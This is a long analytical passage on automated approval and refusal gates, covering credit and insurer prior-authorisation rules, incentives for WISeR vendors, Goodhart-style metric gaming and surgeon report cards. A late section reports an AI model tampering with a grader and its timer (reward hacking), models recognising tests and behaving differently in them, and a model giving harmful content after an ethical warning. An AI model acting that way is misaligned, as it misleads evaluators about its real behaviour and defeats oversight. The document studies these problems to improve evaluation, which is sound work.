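The EU gives applicants stronger rights against automated refusals. Its General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that this restriction can cover a credit agency's score if lenders rely heavily on it. In February 2025, it ruled that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

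National laws implementing the revised Consumer Credit Directive should apply from November 20, 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the directive entitles the applicant to an explanation and a human review of the decision. EU directives also prohibit indirect discrimination based on race or sex in the supply of services, unless the practice is a justified and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. European law therefore retains a concept similar to disparate impact, which the CFPB removed from Regulation B.

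The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Under the 2024 text, most of the resulting duties start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a lender should confirm the date in force. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but doesn't prescribe a metric for credit. A provider that declares a Gini coefficient should therefore state whether the test included any applicants whom the old scorecard would have refused.

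## Prior authorisation by health insurers

Many US health insurers require doctors to get their approval, called prior authorisation, before they will pay for certain treatments. The doctor sends a request with medical records, and the insurer approves it, denies it or asks for more information. A request counts as forbidden here if the insurer's coverage rules exclude the treatment, usually because the patient doesn't need it. A wrongful refusal denies care that the rules cover. Patients and their doctors can appeal, and critics of insurers often cite the results.

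AI can approve simple requests, flag doubtful ones for a clinician or recommend a denial. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026) note in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that AI could give patients faster access to care, but that there are worrying reports of inappropriate denials. Insurers often say that a clinician makes the final decision, but this is reassuring only if the clinician has time to disagree. A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second.

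### The case for checking first

Traditional Medicare, the government's insurance for older and disabled Americans, mostly pays doctors for each service, which can reward them for providing more than patients need. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, has cited an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of US health spending. Unneeded care can also injure patients, for example through surgery to implant a nerve stimulator that does nothing for their pain. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) argues that checking elective procedures with no clear evidence of benefit can save money and protect patients from harm.

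The strength of this argument depends largely on the base rate of unneeded operations. Suppose doctors request 1,000 operations, 300 of them unneeded, and the insurer refuses 200 of the unneeded ones and 50 of the 700 needed ones. It stops four unneeded operations for each needed one it refuses, so, leaving out the cost of paperwork, the check is worthwhile unless a wrongful refusal is more than four times as bad as a wrongful approval. If only 30 of the operations were unneeded, the same error rates would give 20 correct refusals and about 69 wrongful ones. The check would then be worthwhile only if a wrongful approval were at least about 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Prior authorisation is therefore easiest to defend for a short list of treatments that doctors often overuse.

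### Denial rates and appeals

In 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorisation requests, or about 6%. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, adds that patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. The denial rate doesn't separate right decisions from wrong ones, so people turn to appeals for evidence of mistakes.

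Appeals cover only some denials. Suppose that an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of them, and 80 appeals succeed. If we trust the appeal decisions, 80 denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has reviewed the other 900, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if those 900 were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

In general, if patients appeal a share $s$ of denials and win a share $w$ of the appeals, the share of denials that were wrong lies between

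$$sw \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - s(1-w)$$

The width of this range is $1-s$, so it depends only on how many denials patients appeal. If patients win more of their appeals, the range moves up but its width stays the same.

| | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 80% | 8% | 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | about 10% | about 98% |
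| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |

The share of denials that were wrong is probably well below the share of appeals won, because doctors are more likely to spend time on appeals they expect to win. But some people with good cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, in which case the insurer may have made a reasonable decision on the evidence it had.

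### The 90% error rate claimed for nH Predict

The last row of the table comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. It concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with about six million others. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at the age of 91. According to Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm calculated that he needed no more. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

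The complaint's 90% error rate is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. For every 100,000 denials, the alleged figures imply 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Because nobody challenged the other 99,800 denials, these figures are compatible with almost any overall error rate. They also describe UnitedHealth's denials, not the tool's predictions. Measuring the tool's error would require comparing the days it predicted with the days patients needed.

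UnitedHealth replied in 2023 that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It said the tool helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the suit has no merit. But Potter describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, with staff who missed it at risk of discipline. If that is accurate, the tool strongly influenced decisions even if a person formally made each one. Such a target also gives staff a reason to follow the tool's projection when it is wrong.

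In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims but let the plaintiffs pursue those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim depends largely on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs could win without proving any particular error rate. As of late September 2026 the case was still going, and UnitedHealth had been required to hand over internal information.

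A random sample of denials would be far more informative than the appeals. If independent doctors reviewed a sample of 100, they could estimate the share of denials that were wrong to within about 10 percentage points.

### Auditing refusals directly

The inspector general of the US health department published an audit of this kind in 2022. The office drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts examined the case files, and doctors reviewed the medical records where medical need was in question. The office estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Some insurers applied clinical criteria that Medicare doesn't use, and others asked for more documents when the file already contained enough.

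If we treat the 250 cases as a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong denials is about 9% to 18%. In 2018, the same office reported that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 75% of the denials that were appealed between 2014 and 2016, but patients and doctors appealed only 1% of all denials. Based on those appeals alone, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.75% to 99.75%. The appeals came from earlier years and included refusals to pay for care already given, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but reviewing 250 files clearly narrowed the range far more than several years of appeals could.

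The 13% is the share of denials that were wrong. If it still held in 2023, insurers would have wrongly denied about 416,000 requests that year. The wrongful refusal rate, which is the share of valid requests that were denied, would be about 0.9% if all approvals were correct and about 1% if a tenth of them were mistaken. Someone defending insurers can therefore cite a rate of 1%, while a critic can cite 416,000 wrongful denials from the same evidence.

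The audit included no approvals, so it can't show how much unneeded care the insurers let through. A second random sample, of approved requests, would give the wrongful approval rate. The inspector general's sample is also more than seven years old, and insurers' use of AI has changed since then.

### The figures insurers now have to publish

A 2024 federal rule requires insurers in several government-regulated markets to publish prior authorisation figures every year, and the first set, for 2025, was due by March 31, 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures from 14 large insurers. The figures cover Medicare Advantage, privately managed plans in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and plans sold on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov.

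| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federal marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Urgent requests denied | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Appealed standard denials overturned | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Median decision time, standard | 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 days |
| Median decision time, urgent | 0.4 days | 0.8 days | 1 day |

Insurers don't have to report how many denials patients appealed, so a reader can't calculate even the wide ranges above. They also don't have to report the reasons for denials or break the figures down by type of treatment. An insurer that denies 2% of scans and 40% of rehabilitation stays could report the same overall rate as one that denies 12% of each.

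It is hard to compare insurers by their overturn rates. Among Medicare Advantage companies, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials, while Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%. Centene may make more mistakes at first, or it may be more willing to correct them. An insurer that rejected every appeal would report 0%, the best possible score if the figure is read as an error rate. Appeal rules also differ between markets. In Medicare Advantage, an independent reviewer automatically examines any denial the insurer upholds on appeal, which may encourage the insurer to consider the first appeal more carefully.

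The denial rates are also hard to interpret. In April, KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* (2026) quoted UnitedHealthcare's approval rate in Medicare Advantage as 95%. In August, KFF put the company's denial rate for standard requests at 17%. KFF doesn't explain the difference, but its August figures weight each contract by the number of people enrolled, not by the number of requests. If two contracts have the same enrolment, and one denies 3% of 90,000 requests while the other denies 25% of 10,000, the average weighted by enrolment is 14%, although the insurer denied only 5.2% of all requests. KFF found earlier that insurers with more requests per enrollee tend to deny a smaller share, so this weighting may well raise the average. The weighting is also a reason not to conclude from the rates of 6% for 2023 and 12% for 2025 that denials doubled.

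An insurer's denial rate can also rise when its process improves. Some insurers have "gold card" programmes, which exempt doctors from prior authorisation if their requests are nearly always approved. Suppose an insurer denies 100 of 1,000 requests, and the doctors who qualify for exemption made 400 of those requests and received 8 of the denials. After it exempts them, it denies 92 of 600, so its denial rate rises from 10% to 15% although fewer patients are refused. Requiring approval for additional routine treatments would have the opposite effect.

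The median decision time leaves out the patients who wait longest. If software approves 60% of requests within minutes and the other 40% take 12 days, the median is a few minutes. The mean, which insurers also have to publish, is 4.8 days. Neither figure gives the share of decisions that missed the legal deadline, which in 2025 was 14 or 15 days for standard requests, depending on the market. In a July 2025 poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed care they needed in the past two years.

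CMS has proposed requiring insurers to publish the number of requests and appeals and to use standard denominators. That would fix several of these problems, but the proposal doesn't require separate figures for each kind of treatment, and none of the figures would show whether a denial was right.

### How WISeR pays its vendors

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorisation for few services. In January 2026, CMS started a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. In each state, a technology company reviews requests with the help of AI. If a doctor provides the treatment without requesting authorisation first, the company reviews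 the claim before Medicare pays it.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the vendor's payment for each qualifying refusal:

$$\text{payment} = \text{benchmark} \times (1-\text{discount}) \times 25\% \times \text{quality multiplier}$$

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends when a patient gets that treatment in that area. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare was already denying for lack of medical need. With a benchmark of 1,000 dollars, a discount of 4% and a full quality score, the vendor earns 240 dollars for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

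The quality multiplier is 100% for vendors that get at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for those that get 60% to 84%, and 90% for the rest. In the example, the worst score reduces the payment only from $240 to $216. By the formula alone, a vendor whose score fell from the top band to the bottom would still earn more if it made about 12% more refusals that qualified for payment.

CMS argues that other safeguards discourage wrongful refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits the vendors' decisions. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The vendor gets no extra pay for reviewing a request again, and it loses the original payment if it reverses its refusal or if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a vendor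 from the programme.

Most of these safeguards work only if someone challenges the refusal. Suppose the vendor keeps its $240 when nobody does, but loses it and spends $60 on a second review when the doctor gets the refusal reversed. Wrongful refusals are then profitable unless doctors get at least 80% of them reversed. CMS's audits could change this calculation if they caught enough mistakes and led to large penalties.

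Formal appeals are harder to make than resubmissions. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, points out that a doctor can appeal only after providing the treatment and submitting a claim. A doctor who won't operate without knowing that Medicare will pay therefore can't appeal, so a low number of successful appeals would be very weak evidence that WISeR's refusals were right. The firm also notes that earlier Medicare audits with contingency fees led to denials and a large backlog of appeals.

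The incentive affects exemptions too, because a vendor earns nothing from refusing the requests of exempt doctors. Vendors must exempt doctors who make at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved, but they decide which requests count as approved. A doctor whose requests each have a 95% chance of approval has a 9% chance of missing the 90% threshold over ten requests.

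The payment system gives vendors a reason to look for waste, which they might lack under a flat fee. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, so they have less reason to refuse good requests but also less reason to find bad ones. CMS could keep some of the incentive and remove most of the bias by basing pay on how often vendors agree with independent reviewers on a random sample of approvals and refusals.

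In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. A House committee had approved a spending bill that would have blocked its funding, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on December 11.

### WISeR's first results

Early approval rates were low. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a report that about 62% of requests in Texas were initially approved, rising to 84% after a physician's review. If physicians reviewed all the requests that weren't initially approved, they reversed about 58% of those decisions. Records obtained by the EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for them, show that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved.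 Its refusals may have been correct, because CMS chose these services for their high rates of waste, but CMS told the company that its denial patterns raised questions.

Delays are easier to establish. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Some were 23 days old, although the limit was three days. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a plan for meeting its deadlines. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks. The vendors that replied to CMS mostly blamed a rushed start.

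Vendors can also dismiss a request without considering medical need, for example because a patient's number is missing. The doctor then has to submit a new request. A denial rate that leaves out dismissals, or a decision time that restarts with each submission, makes the process look better than it is for the patient.

The best evidence on WISeR's effects is a study of health records by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), patients in the six states received steroid injections for back pain 15% less often in the first half of 2026 than trends elsewhere would predict. Use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower. Neprash and Barnett also looked at services that CMS had planned to include but didn't. Levin-Scherz reports that use of these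 fell by 2% in the WISeR states and rose by 5% elsewhere, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Use of the targeted services fell much more, which suggests that prior authorisation caused most of that drop.

The records include patients who aren't in Medicare, so the drop among people subject to the checks may have been larger. The drop shrank in the second three months, perhaps because doctors learned what the vendors wanted or because patients finally got treatment that had been delayed. Some of the drop may also come from doctors who stopped making requests, which wouldn't show up in a denial rate.

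Neprash and Barnett can't say whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. CMS pays the vendors for averted spending, and a drop in use saves money whether or not patients needed the treatment. To find out, researchers would need to follow the patients who went without treatment, or have independent clinicians judge a random sample of the refused requests.

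## How headline metrics are gamed

WISeR's vendors earn money for refusals, which gives them a reason to distort their figures. People also distort metrics when nobody pays them to, because a good figure can help sell a product or keep a contract. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control events. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

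### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which pursuing a metric can separate it from the goal.

In regressional Goodhart, the version with the highest score is chosen partly because of lucky measurement errors. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a gate, each on its own sample of 100 forbidden requests, and every version has a true wrongful approval rate of 10%. The lowest measured rate will average about 5%, but the winner will still wrongly approve about 10% of forbidden requests when deployed, even though nobody cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric.

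Extremal Goodhart occurs when a metric tracks its goal over the usual range but not outside it. Among ordinary insurers, faster decisions may be a sign of a well-run process, but a doctor who signs one denial a second can't have read the files.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, widening the Codex sandbox would raise the overall approval rate without improving the reviewer.

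Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. If buyers compare fraud filters on a public dataset, a supplier can train its filter on that dataset. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" here, named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Pursuing a metric too far can be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how the gap between the metric and the goal is distributed. Harm is more likely if very large gaps are not too rare. A wrongful approval rate has this problem when a few approvals are catastrophic. A team that keeps lowering the rate could end up with a gate that wrongly approves fewer requests but occasionally lets an agent delete a production database.

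### Gaming and drift

A team can game a metric without knowing it. If it tries dozens of changes and keeps whichever score best, it will gradually fit its gate to the quirks of the test. Training a model against an automatic judge has the same effect, only faster.

Some distortions begin as design mistakes. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a pilot at a global bank in which the original plan for one AI system had the model score its own hallucinations (unsupported statements). The team found the problem when it had to write down its metrics and pass marks before seeing any results.

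A rule against cheating can stop deliberate gaming but not unintentional drift. Both can produce the same misleadingly good figure, so an evaluator should look for evidence that the figure is wrong, without first having to prove intent.

### Ways to improve a figure without improving the gate

One way to game a headline metric is to set the threshold to suit the test's mix of requests. The lenient gate described earlier wrongly approves 10% of forbidden requests and wrongly refuses 1% of permitted ones, while the strict gate's rates are 4% and 5%. On a test where half the requests are forbidden, the strict gate has the higher accuracy, 95.5% against 94.5%. But when only 0.1% of requests are forbidden, and a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the strict gate's errors do 2.7 times as much harm in total.

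A developer can also improve the headline rate by testing mostly on easy cases. Suppose a gate wrongly approves 2% of blatant forbidden requests and 40% of subtle ones. Its wrongful approval rate is 5.8% on a test where nine in ten forbidden requests are blatant, and 21% on one where half are. A reader who sees only the 5.8% can't tell how often the gate approves subtle requests, which may be the ones that determined people send.

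Training on the test questions, or on close copies of them, lowers the reported error rate without making the gate any better on new requests. If a gate wrongly approves 20% of new forbidden requests but has memorised the answers to half of the test, its reported rate is 10%.

Some gates lower their wrongful refusal rate by giving replies that a judge doesn't recognise as refusals, such as a vague lecture on a neighbouring subject. The user still has no answer. Conversely, a judge that looks for phrases of refusal could count a harmful reply as a correct refusal. Deniz and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, sometimes opened with an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. Their test of factual accuracy counts declining to answer as a success, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

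A lender can lower its wrongful refusal rate by discouraging people from applying. Suppose 1,000 people who would repay apply for loans and the lender refuses 150 of them, a rate of 15%. If it adds a web page that warns off 100 of those 150 before they apply, 900 people apply and it refuses 50. The rate falls to 5.6%, although the same 150 people go without a loan. Insurers can similarly improve their figures by making appeals harder. If a longer form halves the number of appeals, fewer denials will probably be overturned, and patients who would have won their appeals don't get the treatment.

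Finally, an owner can move hard requests out of the categories that count as errors. An insurer that approves 5 of the 20 days requested may record an approval. A request that times out may disappear from the figures because it hasn't been refused, and unusable outputs can disappear too. Escalation is harder to judge because it is often the right decision.

### Escalating the hardest 5%

Suppose a gate receives 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them forbidden. A wrongful approval costs $100, a wrongful refusal $5 and a human review $4. The owner starts sending the hardest 500 requests each day to human reviewers and leaves the model and its threshold unchanged. Of those 500, 20 are forbidden and 480 are legitimate. The gate would have approved 12 of the forbidden requests and refused 180 of the legitimate ones. The reviewers approve 5 of the forbidden requests and refuse 24 of the legitimate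 ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gate's wrongful approval rate | 20% (20 of 100) | 10% (8 of 80) |
| Gate's wrongful refusal rate | 3.0% (297 of 9,900) | 1.2% (117 of 9,420) |
| Reviews | 0 | 500 |
| Wrongful approvals, including reviewers' | 20 | 13 |
| Wrongful refusals, including reviewers' | 297 | 141 |
| Cost of errors | $3,485 | $2,005 |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $2,000 |
| Total cost | $3,485 | $4,005 |

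Both reported error rates fall by half or more, but the total cost rises by 15%. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 42 hours of work a day. The system makes fewer mistakes, which saves 1,480 dollars, so the reviews are worthwhile only if they cost less than about 3 dollars each.

The gate's rates would look just as good even if the reviewers stopped reading the requests. They have 500 a day to get through and might approve everything. The system would then make 28 wrongful approvals, 8 more than before the change, but the gate's own rate would still be 10%.

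Ali and colleagues propose treating human reviewers as part of the system under test. An evaluator would plant known defects, record the share that reviewers catch, and report the minutes of review per task. They expect reviewers to catch fewer than 70% of unsupported statements in fluent drafts with citations, and a smaller share as the drafts improve. Their pilot didn't test this hypothesis.

### Surgeon report cards

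The best-known evidence of this kind of gaming comes from heart surgery. In December 1990, New York began to publish each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and it added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published similar reports from November 1992. The figures allowed for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that aren't in the database. Surgeons act as gatekeepers when they decide whether to operate, and patients they turn away can't raise their death rate.

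Suppose 1,000 people need a bypass. Of the 900 healthier ones, 2% die after surgery. Of the 100 sicker ones, 10% die with surgery and 20% without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 28 people die and the published death rate is 2.8%. If they refuse half of the sicker patients, 23 of the 950 people they operate on die, and the published rate improves to 2.4%. But 10 of the 50 people they turned away also die, so total deaths rise from 28 to 33.

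*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this pattern in the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. It compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states, and measured how ill patients were by their hospital use in the previous year. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill than the trend elsewhere would predict. No such shift occurred among heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily select because they arrive as emergencies.

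The researchers also used that comparison group to see what happened to people who didn't get surgery. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1%, but all of the increase was among healthier patients. Among sicker ones, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points on a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker. One version of the analysis found a rise of 0.8 points among sicker patients, and another found no significant change.

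The report cards also had some good effects. Sicker patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which the study used as a rough sign of quality. The researchers still concluded that the policy had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

Other researchers disagree. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) studied elderly patients in New York in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*. According to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, they found no evidence that access to surgery had declined and confirmed that outcomes had improved markedly. Dranove and colleagues object that earlier studies considered only patients who had the operation, so surgical deaths could have fallen because those patients were healthier.

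In *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality of Care?*, Chen and Meinecke (2012) studied a period in the early 1990s when Pennsylvania's surgeons knew that reports were coming but patients couldn't yet read them, so any selection had to come from the surgeons and hospitals. The scheme reduced the death rate among bypass patients by only 0.05 percentage points, which they interpret as a sign of neither selection nor better surgery. Dranove's team dated the effect in Pennsylvania from 1993, after publication, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

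Later reviews haven't settled the argument. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) says that systematic reviews find that public reporting has mostly positive effects on outcomes, but that the underlying studies vary too much for a confident conclusion. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) calls avoidance of high-risk patients the most consistently documented side effect. It cites a survey in which 66% of New York's cardiac surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally high-risk patient whose operation didn't count in the published figures. Some surgeons probably did turn patients away, but it is much less clear whether this outweighed the improvements in care.

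Hospitals can also change how they record patients. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day Surgical Mortality Metric* describes a steep rise between 2006 and 2013 in the share of UK hospital deaths recorded under palliative care. Recording more patients this way can raise a hospital's expected number of deaths, which makes its actual number look better. Some of the rise could come from real growth in palliative care.

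### Graders, tests and memorised questions

An AI model can learn to satisfy a grader without doing the task. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with the scoring of some programming tasks. In one attempt to make a program run faster, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timer. These tasks didn't involve approval decisions, but developers also use automatic judges to train models on when to refuse. If the judge gives high scores to some bad answers, training will reward those answers.

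Models can also recognise tests. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could often tell evaluation transcripts from real use. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of humans. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but even a small difference could matter a lot. Suppose a model wrongly approves 1% of forbidden requests when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects 70% of the test requests, its measured rate is 6.7%, but its rate in real use is 20% if it never suspects a test there.

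It is harder to show that a model has memorised test questions. Deniz and colleagues found that five well-known models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3, had scored at least 93% on established safety tests but handled fewer than 70% of newly generated prompts safely. This gap could come from memorisation, which the researchers didn't measure. They also favoured new prompts on which models disagreed, which would lower some scores even if no model had seen the old questions.

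The rankings point to another cause. The old average combined seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two that scan its output for harmful language. Kendall's tau between that average and the new results was −0.016, which means essentially no agreement. With only the seven refusal tests, it was 0.670. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from averaging two different things. (This doesn't rule out memorisation, because if every developer had trained on the old prompts, all the scores could have risen together without changing the order.)

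The choice of tests can greatly change a model's rank. Qwen3.5-27B came last of 14 models on the old average but third on the new prompts. A developer can therefore make a model look better by choosing which results to advertise, without falsifying any of them.

### Requesters who try again

The people making requests can also defeat a metric. A wrongful approval rate usually describes one attempt, and someone who is refused can rephrase the request or just send it again. If each attempt has an independent chance $a$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

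$$1-(1-a)^k$$

If a system has a 1% chance of wrongly granting each improper request, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful authorisation is about 39% after 50 attempts and 63% after 100. At a rate of 0.1%, it is nearly 10% after 100 attempts.

Attempts are rarely independent, and two gates with the same average error rate can differ greatly in how they handle repeated attempts. Suppose one gate approves any forbidden request 1% of the time at random, while another always approves a particular 1% of forbidden requests and never the rest. Someone who sends the same forbidden request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it approved at least once by the first gate and a 1% chance with the second. Rephrasing is a bigger threat to the second gate than resending, because a patient person can search for wording that falls within the 1% it approves.

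A model's results can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Deniz and colleagues tested whether models would reveal personal details from confidential documents, using six kinds of request. GPT-5 revealed them in 0% of cases with one kind and 93.4% with another. Its average across all six, about 47%, would be a poor estimate of the risk from a person who tried more than one.

Counting attempts also hides whether each person eventually succeeded. If an attacker succeeds on the hundredth try, the log contains 99 correct refusals and one wrongful approval, an error rate of 1%, even though the attacker got what they wanted. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the share of persistent requesters who succeed within a fixed number of attempts. That share depends on the testers' skill, so the evaluator also needs to report who they were and how much time they had.

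An owner may respond by blocking people after several refusals. This makes it harder to keep trying, but it also locks out legitimate users who rephrase because the gate misclassified their request. Attackers with several accounts can switch to another, but most legitimate users have only one.

### What the countermeasures cost

Reporting both error rates is the easiest defence, because it requires little more than a set of legitimate test requests. But the escalation example shows how an owner can improve both rates at once, so reviewers' workload and mistakes must be reported too. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, warns that extra metrics don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, testing students in more subjects doesn't stop those who cheat in exams.

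When a system is judged on several metrics, people can also disagree about which matters most. In the bank's pilot, Ali and colleagues scored two models for drafting credit memos on an index that combines several measures. With equal weights, Llama 4 beat Gemini 2.5 by 2.59 to 2.45. With more weight on avoiding unsupported statements and on accurate citations, Gemini won by 2.62 to 2.37. Anyone who chose the weights after seeing the results could have chosen the winner. Ali's team therefore wants the owner and the risk department to fix the weights and pass marks in advance, and to require a system to pass on every metric. As with the two targets in the retinopathy trial, requiring a pass on every metric makes a good system more likely to fail.

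Private test sets make memorisation harder, but someone has to write and label new questions, and outsiders can't check them. Manheim notes that secrecy wears off as people work out what a metric covers, so a secret test works best if the evaluator uses it once and then replaces it. Even without seeing the questions, a developer can learn from repeated scoring by submitting many versions and keeping the one that does best. Generating questions automatically makes them easier to replace. Deniz and colleagues ran their generator three times and got nearly the same ranking of models on safety each time. But a developer with access to such a generator could produce thousands of similar questions and train on those.

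A random audit of decisions uses real requests, so it avoids the problem of an unrepresentative test. However, it finds wrong refusals much more easily than wrong approvals. In the first worked example, 999 of the 1,089 refusals were wrong, and a reviewer could tell that most were wrong by reading a few dozen. Only 10 of the 98,911 approvals were wrong, so even a random sample of 1,000 would probably include none of them. An auditor can sample more heavily from approvals with scores near the threshold and correct for this afterwards, but will still tend to miss forbidden requests that the gate approved with high confidence. Staff can also game an audit by tidying up the files if they learn in advance which cases the auditor has chosen. The auditor should therefore draw the sample after the decisions are final, from records that the staff can't edit.

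Fixing the denominator means counting every request that arrives, including those that time out, go to a reviewer or get only part of what they asked for. This prevents several of the kinds of gaming described above but requires better record-keeping. The metric can still be gamed through the definition of a request. A lender that warns people off before they apply can report honestly on every application it receives and still leave those people out. Dranove's team avoided the same problem by following everyone who had a heart attack, not just those who had surgery. An evaluator of a lending gate could start counting when someone first opens the website, although many of those visitors would never have applied anyway.

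Leaving some hard cases out of the figures can be reasonable. Leivaditis and colleagues report that risk-averse behaviour decreased when some public reporting schemes stopped counting heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood. Doctors no longer had to worry that treating these patients would spoil their record. But the exemption gives hospitals a reason to record borderline patients as in shock, so somebody has to check the diagnoses.

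Outside evaluators have less to gain from a good result, but they charge for their time and need access to the system and its records. If the developer chooses and pays them, it can rehire whoever was lenient last time, or give them a more cautious version than the one it sells. The retinopathy trial partly addressed this by having an outside contractor hold the locked system until the trial ended. That is harder for a gate that its developer updates every few weeks, because each update can make the last evaluation outdated.
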